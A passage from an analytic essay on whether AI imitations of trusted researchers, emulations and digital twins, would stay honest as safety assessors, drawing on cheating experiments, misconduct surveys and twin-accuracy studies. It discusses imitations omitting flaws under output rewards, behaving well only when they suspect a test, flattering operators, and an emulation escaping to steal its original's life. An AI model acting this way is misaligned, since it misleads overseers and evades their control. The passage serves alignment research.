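| Passed the stressful test | 92% | 56% |
| Certainly honest in any setting, apart from lapses | 95% | 90% |

A laboratory that chose the person to imitate at random and gave the imitation a supportive setting would do about as well as one that had somehow found a person certain to be honest and put the imitation under stress. The figures depend on the invented inputs, but the pattern will appear whenever nearly everyone behaves well in the supportive setting and vetting leaves much uncertainty about who would behave well under stress. Real settings can differ this much, as the variations in Milgram's experiments did.

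Doris says in *Character and Consistency* that the safest prediction is, surprisingly often, that a person will do what most people do in that situation. If he is right, anyone who wants to build an AI imitation of a trusted researcher should ask how people in general behave under the pressures the imitation will face before choosing whom to copy.

The choice of person would still matter. On these numbers, the stressful test adds 14 percentage points in the stressful setting, and finding someone certain to be honest would add 48. But a laboratory that takes the best available candidate may not have found such a person. Vranas compares this to a letter recommending someone as the best philosopher currently on the market, which impresses a hiring committee only because the committee assumes that some philosophers on the market are good. He adds that we rarely see one person behave admirably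 and another deplorably in the same situation, so there is usually little evidence even for ranking them.

The table understates the value of tests in one way. In its figures, candidates outside the honest group who pass the stressful test once are no more likely than the others outside it to pass again. But people behave fairly predictably when much the same situation recurs, so someone who has resisted a particular pressure once will probably resist it again. A test that reproduced the pressures of the job would therefore be worth more than 14 points. A laboratory could put copies of an imitation through such a test many times, but it would have to know those pressures to design the test.

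## What would be new about an imitated researcher's circumstances?

Nobody can list every pressure in a job that doesn't exist yet, but several follow from what an imitation is. Suppose a laboratory runs a faithful imitation of Alice and asks it to judge whether new AI systems are safe. It would face at least these changes:

| What changes | How it could affect conduct | Nearest human evidence |
|---|---|---|
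| Rewards depend on output | Temptation to overstate results or leave out flaws | Cheating experiments, surveys of researchers |
| Operators record everything, but no peer knows the imitation | More fear of detection, less concern for reputation | Experiments on observed and unobserved cheating |
| Colleagues, family and ordinary expectations disappear | Loss of the people who kept Alice careful | Experiments on conformity, obedience and norms |
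| Copies work side by side, and some end after one task | Shared blind spots, no future to protect | None |
| The imitation runs fast, and operators pause or restart it | Long waits, gaps, isolation from slower people | None that comes close |
| It knows or suspects that it is a copy, or in a test | Good conduct put on for the test, or indifference | Experiments that deceive their participants |
| Operators can delete it | Fear, flattery, resentment | Forced labour |
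| Its verdicts affect very many people | Caution or overconfidence, and attention from manipulators | History, and some small experiments |

An emulation would experience all of this. A predictive imitation might feel nothing, but if it is faithful and takes its circumstances into account, it will produce what Alice would produce in them, even if they would make her lonely or frightened. Its developers could train it to answer as though it were still at Alice's desk, but then it would have to misunderstand its own situation while doing work in which that situation matters.

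### Rewards tied to output

Economists often measure lying with a die. A participant rolls it in private, reports the number and receives that much money. The experimenter can't catch any single liar but can tell when a group's reports are too high to be luck. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 429 versions of this experiment and a similar one with coin flips, covering more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On a scale where 0 means that everybody told the truth and 1 means that everybody claimed the top prize, the average was 0.234, so people passed up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. They lied about as much when the stakes were $50 as when they were a few cents.

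In other experiments, too, the size of the reward mattered little. In *Experimental evidence of the effect of financial incentives and detection on dishonesty*, participants reported how many of ten puzzles they had solved, unaware that all ten were unsolvable. With good pay and no threat of detection, they cheated by only about 14% on average, and they cheated less when paid more. In *Does competitive winning increase subsequent cheating?*, participants took 10.3% of what they could have stolen when the maximum was £3, and 6.5% when it was £50. Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, in *The Truth About Lies* (2019), pooled 565 experiments and found one clear exception. In sender–receiver games, where one participant advises another and often earns more by misleading him, people lied more when the rewards were higher.

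The methodology blog Data Colada argues that even the coin-flip studies in Gerlach's collection differ too much to combine meaningfully. Bartoš (2024), in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, analysed 286 statistical tests from 99 of the collected articles. He estimated that only about 38% of the significant results would replicate, and found results that looked too good to be true in 11 of the 61 articles with several tests. He attributes much of this to a preference for publishing significant results. That preference should weaken claims that some intervention makes people honest more than it weakens the finding that reward size has little effect, because the second is a null result. A bigger worry about these experiments is that $50 is trivial compared with a career, let alone with an emulation's continued existence.

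Surveys of researchers are closer to Alice's job. Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, received 6,813 completed questionnaires from academics in the Netherlands. For the two most serious questions, they used a method that partly randomizes answers, so that no single answer reveals what a respondent did. They estimated that 4.3% had fabricated data or results in the previous three years and 4.2% had falsified them. About half (51.3%) frequently engaged in at least one of 11 lesser offences. The most common were not publishing valid negative studies (17.5%) and not saying enough about a study's flaws in publications (17%). Yet respondents averaged 6.1 on a seven-point scale of support for scientific norms.

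Researchers who felt more pressure to publish were more likely to admit to the lesser offences. Each standard deviation of extra pressure multiplied the odds by 1.22, which would raise the share admitting them from 51.3% to about 56%, and two standard deviations would raise it to about 61%. Researchers who expected reviewers to detect an offence were less likely to admit to fabrication or falsification, with an odds ratio of 0.62, which would lower the share from 4.3% to about 2.7%. A survey at one moment can't show what causes what, since a struggling researcher may both feel pressed and cut corners. At the institutions where Gopalakrishna and colleagues could calculate the response rate, only about a fifth of the academics invited took part.

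An older review, *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research* (Fanelli, 2009), put the share of scientists who admitted ever having fabricated, falsified or modified data or results at 1.97%. The Dutch figures are higher although they cover only three years, perhaps because the method made it safer to confess. *Understanding of researcher behavior is required to improve data reliability* notes that few studies have examined how researchers respond to the incentives around them. It cites a survey of 3,247 early- and mid-career scientists which suggested that a feeling of injustice may contribute to questionable practices. An emulation that works without pay on tasks it didn't choose could have plenty of reason to feel unjustly treated.

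This evidence suggests that tying an imitation's rewards to output would lead to more omissions rather than to wholesale fraud. But omissions matter more in a safety assessment than in an article. An article that plays down its flaws is one of thousands, and other researchers may correct it, whereas a safety assessment that leaves out the one serious flaw has failed at its only purpose.

### Who is watching

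After testing many possible explanations, *Preferences for Truth-telling* concludes that people mainly refrain from lying because they want to be honest and to be seen as honest. The second motive depends on an audience, and an imitation's audience would be unusual. Its operators could record every word and replay any episode, but they might not understand the research well enough to spot a misleading summary. The people whose good opinion Alice valued might not know that the imitation exists.

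Gerlach and colleagues also compared settings and found that about 49% of participants lied in laboratories, 41% online or by telephone, and 26% in field experiments. After adjusting for differences in the tasks used and other differences between the studies, the share of liars was still 15 percentage points lower in the field than in the laboratory. Nobody knows why. Perhaps people in a laboratory treat the task as a game with somebody else's money. If so, an imitation that sees its world as artificial might take its duties less seriously than Alice takes hers.

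In the same analysis, however, the share of liars was 7 points lower where experimenters had deceived participants about the procedure. Gerlach and colleagues suggest that the participants grew suspicious, felt watched and behaved better. The economist Robin Hanson expects something similar of emulated workers, or "ems". In *The Age of Em* (2016), which forecasts an economy built on them, he supposes that ems agree to spend some of their time in simulations that they can't tell from reality. He expects that an em in an unusual situation will suspect a simulation and therefore be especially loyal and reliable. This would help operators as long as the suspicion lasted. But the imitation would then behave worst when it felt sure that a situation was real, and its good conduct under suspicion would be poor evidence of how it would behave then.

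### Alone, or among copies

Merritt thinks good conduct depends on the friends and colleagues who keep expecting it. An imitation of Alice could lose all of them at once, along with her family, her neighbours and any prospect of going home. Polar crews and astronauts are the closest comparison, but they volunteer for a fixed term. Researchers also mostly study their mood and health, not their honesty.

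Experiments show that small pieces of social information affect how many people lie. Gerlach and colleagues scored each experiment −1 if participants heard that everybody else had cheated, +1 if they received an ethical reminder, and 0 if neither happened. The share of liars was 18 percentage points lower for each one-point increase in this score, a result that came mostly from the sender–receiver games. An imitation with no colleagues would get its idea of normal conduct from its instructions and from whatever it could see of other AI systems.

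A laboratory could run many copies of the imitation so that it had colleagues, but they would all be imitations of Alice. Dissenters like those in Asch's and Milgram's experiments are useful because they see things differently, whereas copies of Alice would tend to miss the same flaws. If one copy saw the others cutting corners, this would confirm its own inclinations.

Copying also changes how risk is spread. Suppose that 4% of researchers would falsify a result under some pressure, and that this depends entirely on the person. A laboratory that puts 1,000 different researchers under that pressure can expect about 40 to falsify results, and at least one almost certainly will. If it instead runs 1,000 copies of one researcher chosen at random, there is a 96% chance that none will falsify anything and a 4% chance that all of them will. The expected number is still 40, but if the copies do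 falsify results, there will be no honest ones among them to notice. If falsifying depended entirely on the occasion, the copies would vary as much as different researchers do. Real conduct lies somewhere between, but people tend to act alike when much the same situation recurs, so with copies doing identical jobs, the outcome would probably be closer to all of them falsifying or none.

Nobody knows how being one of many copies affects a person. In Hanson's forecast, most ems are temporary. An em makes a copy at the start of the working day, the copy does a task that may feel like an hour, and then it retires or ends. Hanson thinks ems will see this as a part of their lives that they choose not to remember, rather than as death. But he describes workers who are comfortable with being copied. Alice's colleagues would have picked her for her honesty and skill, so she might react quite differently.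 A copy that expects to end tonight also has less to fear from reviewers who will read its work next month, and fear of reviewers was associated with honesty in the Dutch survey.

### Speed and pauses

The sceptical memo's limit for early emulations is five times human speed. At that speed, an emulation that waits a day for a human colleague's answer experiences the wait as five days. Hanson expects emulations to typically run at 1,000 times human speed, which would make the same wait last about two years and nine months for the emulation. An emulation running that fast could be allowed to telephone its family and still be practically alone.

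Fast copies would also age. Hanson expects emulated minds to become inflexible with experience, until within a few subjective centuries they can no longer compete with younger ones. Before then, age might make them more honest. Gerlach and colleagues found that the probability of lying was 0.28 percentage points lower for each extra year of a participant's age, or about 8 points over 30 years. They compared people of different ages at one time, so the difference may be due to generation rather than ageing. Most of the participants were also in their twenties, so the figure can't be used to predict how Alice would behave at a subjective age of 200.

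Pausing has even less of a human counterpart. People lose hours to sleep or anaesthesia, but they wake up among the same acquaintances. An operator could stop an emulation in the middle of an argument and restart it a year later, or restart it from a saved state so that it does not remember already refusing a request. An emulation that its operators reset each evening would not know to be wary, as Alice would, of somebody who had tried to talk it into something the day before.

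### Operators who control its existence

Competition would shape imitated workers partly by determining who gets copied. In Hanson's forecast, most wages go to copies of the 1,000 most productive originals, wages fall close to the cost of running the hardware, and emulated workers ("ems") work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day. More competition brings more punishment at work, and ems flatter their bosses more and criticize them less than people do now. Hanson derives the forecast from standard economics and assumes competitive, lightly regulated markets, so it would not cover a laboratory that ran one emulation and treated it carefully. But if many firms could copy many different people, Alice would have to compete with ems who produce more because they worry less.

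The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing the book for Econlib (2016), thinks Hanson underrates this selection. In Caplan's view, employers would copy humble workaholics who serve without complaint, and would have little reason to treat them gently. Hanson argues that employers would seldom use pain to motivate workers, since they hardly ever use it in advanced industrial jobs today. Caplan answers that free workers would quit if employers tried it, but ems could not. He cites Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution if they failed to build a bomb in time, and thinks this fear motivated them powerfully.

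That is probably the closest human parallel to a researcher whose operators control its existence, but it fits Alice's kind of work badly. Setting off a bomb shows whether the physics is right, so a frightened physicist can save himself only by doing the physics correctly. Nobody can test a safety assessment so directly, which means an assessor that is frightened can save itself by writing what its operators want to read.

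Caplan takes some comfort in expecting that docile emulations would pose no serious threat to mankind. But docility is a defect in a safety researcher, who sometimes has to tell the people in charge to stop. Hanson lists agreeableness and conscientiousness among the traits that competition would favour, and both were associated with obedience in the Milgram-style experiment Alfano describes.

### Influence, and judgement outside its usual range

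A trusted imitation would probably have more influence than Alice ever had, since a laboratory might release or withhold powerful systems on its word. Historical examples of unchecked power are discouraging, but rulers already differed from other people in ways that helped them gain power, so history can't show what power alone did to them. Laboratory studies typically give students an hour's authority over something small, or ask them to remember having had power, which is uncomfortably close to priming. One result from the cheating experiments is mildly hopeful. In sender–receiver games, the share of false messages was 1 percentage point lower for each additional dollar that a lie could cost the other person. People do take harm to others into account, at least when the victim is one identifiable person and the sum is small.

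Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, argued more generally in 2018 that distributional shift probably disrupts human values and moral judgement much as it disrupts machine-learning systems. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes his description of a human being as a badly designed AI, safe only in the sense that it has "passed certain tests for a very narrow distribution of inputs". In his view, even well-meaning AI could give people power too fast for their moral development to keep up, put them in situations where their values give effectively random answers, or come up with moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. He suspects that people behave sensibly only in a small range of possible situations, and that the limits of that range are hard to find.

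One commenter thought the comparison was weaker than it looks. People can reason explicitly and know something about the limits of their knowledge, the commenter argued, so they should be able to notice when a case is strange and distrust their first reaction. The commenter said that explicit reasoning has already worked well in environments very unlike those in which humans evolved, but agreed that quick, intuitive value judgements would be badly wrong outside familiar conditions. Dai answered that intuition and reasoning do check each other, but that both can err in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already want to believe. He cited Nazism and cults as cases in which other humans overcame this check, and doubted that it would hold against a more powerful manipulator. He added that someone who notices that her value judgements are confused still has to decide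 what to do.

The commenter's reply helps the case for imitating a researcher, because research leaves time for explicit reasoning, and Alice could report that a question lies beyond her. Whether an imitation would do so depends on its other circumstances. If its operators reward finished assessments, "I can't judge this" counts as a failure. If it has no colleagues, nobody can tell it that an argument it finds compelling is odd.

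Dai's second concern is deliberate manipulation. He thinks attack is easier than defence, because a manipulator can easily check whether its target has been persuaded, whereas a defender has to distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion. The imbalance would be worse for an imitation, because an attacker could rehearse on a copy of it, which no human being's opponent has ever been able to do. Hanson expects ems to fear mind-theft, in which somebody obtains and runs an illicit copy. A thief could try thousands of arguments on a stolen copy of Alice, resetting it after each failure, and then use the successful argument on every other copy.

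### Whether a copy would stay loyal

Cole Wyeth argued in 2025 for aligning AI by uploading people. He is confident that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original, and thinks near-perfect alignment between the two is possible for some people but not for all. Because scanning a brain well enough to upload it is not yet possible, he suggests training an imitation from scratch on a person's choices and recordings of her brain activity. The trainers would supply older and older recordings as training went on, so that the system had to predict her choices rather than read them off the recordings.

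Wyeth admits that an emulation might try to break out and steal its original's life if the original forced it to work constantly for no reward, and that torture could probably turn almost any emulation against its original. He thinks such cases are a small share of what might happen, and says he wouldn't exploit his own copy. He also expects the emulation to drift from its original over time unless someone acts to prevent it.

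Commenters pressed both points. One feared that people could keep emulations on private servers and do anything to them undetected, and argued that big differences in power have led to abuse throughout history. Another said his values had changed in ten years, so a copy of him running faster would soon diverge from him. Wyeth replied that people usually endorse the way their values change. The commenter objected that this is mostly a tautology, because people judge the change by the values they ended up with. In the same discussion, Dai called uploading carefully selected people "somewhat ok" but a lot scarier than the plan he preferred, partly because power corrupts.

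Wyeth's argument is more reassuring for the original than for anyone else. A laboratory that runs an emulation of Alice wants it to be loyal to the work and to the public, but an emulation that is fond of Alice could still resent the laboratory. The cases he excludes therefore include the conditions that matter most here. He treats unpaid, unbroken work under somebody else's control as an abuse by a foolish original, but Hanson and Caplan expect competition to produce roughly those conditions.

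### Pressures and trivial cues

The changes in the table are mostly of the kind that Alfano expects to have strong effects. A supervisor who can delete the imitation, a reward for finishing, and the absence of anyone who would be disappointed all add or remove reasons for acting well. The failure of the dime and priming studies may mean that small things don't sway people much, and perhaps that Alice is sturdier than the situationists thought, but it gives a defender of the transfer argument less reason for confidence about changes like these.

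The cheating experiments complicate this. Money is an obvious reason to lie, yet multiplying the payoff 500-fold had no measurable effect on the amount of lying. The link between publication pressure and questionable practices is also modest, so it would be a mistake to assume that conduct worsens in proportion to temptation. What other people do, whether anybody can check, and what an authority demands seem to matter more than the size of the prize. Speed, pausing and resetting hardly count as reasons. If they affect conduct, it is probably through fatigue, confusion or narrowed attention, as noise may do, and the evidence for that is thin. The cheating experiments therefore give some reassurance about pay, but the failed replications give little about deletion, isolation or the lack of a dissenter.

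Some of the changes could make the imitation behave better than Alice. It would have no grant to renew and no rivals to publish ahead of. Nearly 70% of the Iranian medical academics surveyed in *Assessing research misconduct in Iran* agreed that their publications would be better without publication pressure. According to Academica's *Research pressures rising as time, funding decline*, only 45% of more than 3,000 researchers in a 2025 survey had enough time for research, and 68% felt more pressure to publish than two years earlier. An imitation could have all the time it needed, and hurry is one of the more likely causes of the seminarians' bad conduct. Its operators could also start every working day from a well-rested saved state.

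However, a career restrains people as well as tempting them. UTS's *What drives academic misconduct by professors and research students* (2026) describes a survey by Paul Burke and colleagues in which around a third of researchers had felt pressure to engage in questionable practices. Burke concludes that prevention depends mainly on incentives, deterrence and perceived consequences, and Academic Jobs reports that formal training and policies were among the weakest influences. Without her career, Alice would no longer have to publish to keep her job, but the prospect of losing it would no longer restrain her either.

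The benefits also depend on who pays for the hardware. Restarting a copy from a saved, rested state costs almost nothing, so operators would probably do it, although the copy would forget whatever it had learned since that state was saved. At the memo's hourly rates, though, an emulation that spent a 40-hour week reconsidering a conclusion would cost its laboratory between $800,000 and $3.2 million, so someone would surely ask it to decide sooner.

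## Do AI models of individual people act as those people would?

An imitation of Alice would have to be a good copy of her to respond to these pressures as she would. Nobody can test this for emulations yet, but researchers have begun to test it for predictive imitations called digital twins, which are language models that answer questions as one particular person.

### How researchers build digital twins

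The simplest way to imitate a person with an AI model is to put her interviews, survey answers or writings into the model's prompt and ask it to answer questions as she would. Fine-tuning trains the model further on her words, which changes the model itself. Retrieval finds the passages in her records that are relevant to each question and puts only those in the prompt.

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, compared these methods on ten years of one volunteer's private messages. Fine-tuning mostly captured how the volunteer wrote, retrieval did better on opinions and preferences, and combining them worked best. Seven friends who had known the volunteer for at least three years then ranked the real replies against the imitations, and they put the real reply first more often than any imitation. Five strangers who had read only a basic profile of the volunteer preferred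 one of the imitations to the real replies. The study used a small language model, so a current one might do better. Even so, a laboratory that wants to know whether it has a good copy of Alice should ask her friends, since a poor copy may convince strangers.

The best-known twins come from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. The researchers put each transcript into a model's prompt and had the model answer 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes. The twins gave the same answer as their person 69% of the time, compared with 27% for random guessing. The participants themselves repeated only 81% of their answers when they retook the survey two weeks later. The widely quoted figure of 85% is relative accuracy,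 which is 69% divided by 81%. Twins given only a person's age, gender, race and politics reached 71% on this scale.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, built a public dataset of the same kind, with 2,058 Americans' answers to 500 questions on personality, reasoning, money and other topics. The researchers withheld each person's answers to a set of classic experiments on biased judgement and to a pricing study, then had a model predict them from the rest. They scored predictions by closeness, so predicting 6 for a person who chose 5 on a seven-point scale earns 83%. The model's predictions scored 72%, and people's own answers when asked again scored 82%. Dividing the first score by the second gives a relative accuracy of 88%. Random answers scored 59%, which is a relative accuracy of 72%.

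### High accuracy without the person

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the people in that dataset back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. They varied how much information they gave the model about each person.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Average correlation with the person's answers |
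|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | .629 | .00 |
| Nothing about the person | .734 | .08 |
| 14 demographic facts | .746 | .15 |
| The full record of over 500 answers | .748 | .20 |

Giving a model hundreds of answers about a person made it about one percentage point more accurate than a model given no information about that person. The correlation, which measures how well the models capture differences between people on each question, rose more but stayed low.

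The two measures can give different results, as an invented example shows. Five researchers rate, from 0 to 10, how readily they would tell a manager to stop a project, and three models predict their ratings.

| | Own answer | Flat model | Backwards model | Shifted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 9 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Ben | 8 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Chloe | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Dan | 6 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Eve | 5 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
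| Accuracy | | 88% | 84% | 70% |
| Correlation | | none | –.89 | 1 |

The flat model predicts the average answer for everybody and is the most accurate, because few people are far from the average. The backwards model is nearly as accurate, but its predictions wrongly suggest that Eve is the one who would speak up. The shifted model is the least accurate, but it is the only one that would help somebody choose between Alice and Eve. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that a few real answers are enough to correct a shift like that one, but no correction can add information about individuals that the predictions lack. They reconstructed 12 behavioural studies and found that twins could reproduce an experiment's average effect while revealing little about who differed from the average. Reassigning such twins at random among the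 people they imitate would not change the average.

Correlations can also mislead. Peng and colleagues note that the interview study correlated answers across questions for each person, rather than across people for each question. Nearly everyone rates "I check my work" higher than "I would fake data", so a model that reproduces this pattern will correlate well with any individual's answers to such questions.

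Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, made a comparison missing from the earlier studies. They predicted each person's answer by averaging other people's answers to the same question. These averages beat the twins by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100 in all four datasets, two of which came from Toubia's and Peng's groups.

The twins missed most of the stable differences between people's answers, so whim alone does not explain their errors. Participants in *Twin-2K-500* had answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, and Ahn and colleagues found that 61% of the variation around the average answer persisted from one occasion to the next. Of that 61%, 55 points were specific to a person and a question, as when somebody likes jazz more than most people do but likes cilantro less. The other 6 points reflected a person's general tendency across all the questions. The twins recovered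 about a third of the general tendency and a tenth of the specific part. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of the specific part.

This result is not enough to support Doris's local traits, because the general tendency here is to give higher answers than other people to a mixed set of questions, which is very different from a trait like honesty. But it does show a problem for anyone building a twin, since most of what stays constant about a person is specific, and the models miss that part.

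Richer information helped a little, but more recent models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1. Fine-tuning restored the natural spread of human answers in one dataset, but in both datasets with a fine-tuned model, that model recovered less of the specific part than the original model had. Some of the missing information was in the records. A simple regression, trained on how other people had answered the same question, got about three times as much out of the *Twin-2K-500* records as the language model did.

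The most favourable result comes from *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann 2026). Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 participants in a German household panel, which had collected more than 900 answers from each person in 2023 alone, and tested the twins on 183 held-back questions. The best version reached 78.8% accuracy, and the best correlation, from a different model, was .59, three times the figure in Peng and colleagues' study. The most likely reason is that the held-back questions came from the same survey as the answers in the prompt, whereas Peng and colleagues wrote new studies. Ahn and colleagues found a similar contrast within one dataset. Their twins captured 13 points of person-specific variation on questions about public policy, where the records were informative, and less than half a point on the others.

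So an AI twin's accuracy depends on how close the question is to something already on record about the person. This makes a twin less reliable in circumstances the person has never been in.

### The average person underneath

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which their twins distorted people. The twins' answers varied too little from one twin to another, and were closer to the blank model's answers than to those of the people they imitated. The differences between twins followed demographic stereotypes. The twins were more accurate for people who were richer, better educated or politically moderate. Their answers leaned towards certain opinions, showing more trust in other people and more acceptance of algorithmic hiring than the real people's answers did. They were also too rational and showed too much knowledge.

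The last distortion can be large. *Twin-2K-500* included a hypothetical vaccine with a 5% chance of killing the patient, against a flu with a 10% chance of doing so. About 45% of people refused it, compared with 4% of their twins. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, repeated the test with other models and found that five of them refused at rates between 0.2% and 9.4%. The twins arguably chose better than the people they modeled, but they did not reproduce those people's choices.

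The pull towards the middle most distorts imitations of unusual people. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave several older models a person's Facebook posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as that person. The posts didn't consistently help, and for people with very high or very low scores the models often stayed near the centre of the scale. Alice's colleagues would have chosen her because they thought she was exceptional. In the invented table, the flat model turns both her 9 and Eve's 5 into a 7, so a laboratory that copied Eve by mistake would end up with the same imitation.

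Better data and models reduce this problem for survey answers. In a 2026 revision of their study, Park and colleagues gave a more recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, both interviews and survey answers. The resulting twins agreed with their own person 73% of the time and with a blank version of the model 64% of the time. Twins built from demographic facts alone were closer to the blank version than to their own person.

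### From answers to conduct

Nearly all of this concerns what people say on questionnaires, but somebody who relies on Alice cares about what she does. In the interview study's one direct test of behaviour, participants played five economic games for real money, deciding, for instance, how much of a sum to share with a stranger. In the revised version of the paper, the twins' predictions missed by 0.27 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the group average for everyone missed by 0.28, and the participants' own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. Richer information about a person, which had helped so much with the survey, didn't help here. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture people's values and self-image but not how these turn into behaviour when money or reputation is at stake.

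Of the results in the literature, this one should most worry a defender of the transfer argument. A two-hour interview reveals roughly as much as a thorough employer learns about a candidate, yet when there was something to gain, a model given the full transcript did no better than a guess based on people in general.

Other tests have similar results, though none is quite the right test. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) compares simulated computer users with published findings about real ones. The simulations scored 65.9 on average for attitudes and 56.1 for behaviour, which depends more on cues in the situation. These scores are for populations, not individuals. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports that a model playing a cooperation game in a network reproduced how much groups of people cooperated,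 but not how individuals differed or how their decisions depended on conditions.

*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on three months of real activity by 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, 2.12 million actions in all. The models had to predict what each user would do next when browsing, shopping or complaining to customer service. Most scored below 40% at predicting simple acts such as liking or sharing a video. The simulated users did too much, resembled each other too closely, and were unrealistically polite. The models had particular trouble playing dissatisfied customers, and Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the training that makes models agreeable. This matters for AI copies of safety researchers, because a researcher's most valuable act may be to object, and a polite copy of a stubborn researcher would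 lack the trait that made her worth copying.

Similarly, Peng and colleagues found that on questions where one reply makes a person look good, the twins' answers correlated less with those of the people they modelled. The twins seemed to lean towards the flattering reply. Questions about whether someone is honest about their own failures are of this kind.

A few tests varied the circumstances. Zhang and Ma had AI twins answer questions from the Covid pandemic while changing the date and the news in the prompt, and sometimes inventing events. Most models recognized the changes, but the accuracy of their predictions changed little. This suggests that the predictions did not depend mainly on the circumstances people were living through.

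No published study appears to have tested whether twins built only from records of particular people in calm, familiar conditions behave as those people do when they are hurried, given orders, left alone with a chance to cheat, or outnumbered. The money games come closest, but their stakes were small and their rules clear. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) notes that the interview study also leaves out judges who know the person well, live interaction, and change over time.

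Researchers could run such a test by repeating the experiment with unsolvable puzzles on people who have already given two-hour interviews. That experiment identifies everyone who cheats. The usual die-rolling experiments would not work because they don't reveal which individuals lied.

### What vetting the original reveals about the twin

Suppose that vetting correlates at .3 with whether a researcher would admit an embarrassing error, and that a twin's conduct correlates at .2 with its original's. The .2 comes from survey answers, so it may well be too high for conduct. If vetting predicts the twin's conduct only by predicting the original's, it correlates with the twin's conduct at about .3 × .2, or .06. In the earlier example, such vetting raised the chance of picking a researcher who would admit the error from 50% to 65%, but it raises the chance that her twin would admit it only to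 53%. With the German correlation of .59 in place of .2, the twin's chance would be about 59%.

So vetting Alice, which gave only modest information about her, gives almost none about a twin of this quality. The twin isn't necessarily dangerous, since an imitation that falls back on a trusting, well-informed, rather polite average person might behave better than Alice on many occasions. But its good conduct would then come from the company's training of the underlying model, and a laboratory would have to find out how that model behaves under strange conditions, whoever it is imitating.

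### Reproducing an if-then profile

On Mischel and Shoda's account, a twin should reproduce both Alice's average and her if-then pattern. Suppose she admits mistakes 90% of the time to a colleague in private and 40% of the time in front of her director, while researchers in general do so 70% and 60% of the time. Both averages are 65%. A twin that behaves like researchers in general would match Alice's average but be off by 20 points in each setting.

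Suppose Alice does the honest thing in situation s at rate A(s), her imitation does so at rate I(s), and people in general do so at rate M(s). A test of the profile would compare I(s) – M(s) with A(s) – M(s) over many situations. In the example, Alice's differences are +20 and –20 percentage points, and her imitation's are both 0. Comparing the differences gives a model no credit for predicting how people usually behave.

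The situations have to vary in ways that mean something to Alice, such as who is listening and whether she feels sure of herself. *Exploring a Gamified Personality Assessment Method through Interaction with LLM Agents* (2025) makes the related point that a single context brings out only one conditional expression of a personality, so an assessor has to watch a person in several. Researchers would also need to observe Alice more than once in each situation, because no imitation can be expected to match her more closely than she matches herself. Her twin should fit her better than it fits other people, which they could check by swapping twins at random. When Ahn and colleagues did this with survey predictions, the correlation they were checking, already small, nearly disappeared.

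Above all, the twin's data must leave out some kinds of situation. Ahn and colleagues found that a person's earlier answer to a question was by far the best predictor of their next answer to it, but nobody has an earlier answer for a situation that Alice has never faced. A twin proves little by repeating how she behaves in front of her director if that behavior was in its data. But if the data cover only her behavior with colleagues and the twin still correctly predicts that she will go quiet in front of the director, it has captured something about her.

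*Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026) applies Mischel and Shoda's theory to simulated people, separating their stable dispositions from what each situation activates. It measures agreement with human social judgements on benchmarks, so it doesn't yet test behaviour.

Even a twin that passed every such test would face situations in which it can't be compared with Alice. Researchers can hurry Alice or put her in front of her director, but they can't pause her for a year or run a thousand copies of her side by side, so A(s) has no observed value in those situations.

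## How much does the imitating model itself change with the situation?

Nobody can pause Alice for a year, but researchers can put the language model that imitates her into almost any situation they can describe in words. They have good reason to, because a predictive imitation can change its conduct for two separate reasons. Alice would act differently in different circumstances, and a faithful imitation should change as she does. The model doing the imitating also reacts to its circumstances, and those reactions may have nothing to do with Alice. (An emulation would have only Alice's own changes, plus any errors in the simulation.)

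A simple formula shows how much this can matter. As before, A(s) and I(s) are the rates at which Alice and her imitation act honestly in situation s. Let B(s) be the rate for the same language model when it imitates nobody, and suppose that the imitation mixes A(s) and B(s):

I(s) = w × A(s) + (1 − w) × B(s),

where w is the share of Alice that the imitation has captured. To use invented numbers, let w be .3, and suppose that a tight deadline lowers Alice's rate from 95% to 85% and the blank model's from 98% to 68%. The imitation's rate then falls from about 97% to 73%. Alice accounts for 3 of those 24 points and the model for the other 21, so a laboratory that knew exactly how Alice behaves under deadlines would still have missed most of the problem. Real imitations won't mix so neatly, but the digital twins in the survey studies often stayed close to the blank model's answers, which suggests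 that w is small at present.

### Irrelevant stories before a moral choice

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) draws on situationism. The researchers collected 60 "moral distractors", half short stories and half pictures, with equal numbers of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. One story describes coffee and a newspaper on a Saturday morning, another brushing out an elaborate hairdo after a party, and a third a drunk man, stinking of urine, who grabs "your" sleeve outside a station. The researchers left out anything grave enough to excuse a person from her usual duties, such as a death in the family. They followed each story with the word "Later" and then an unrelated moral dilemma.

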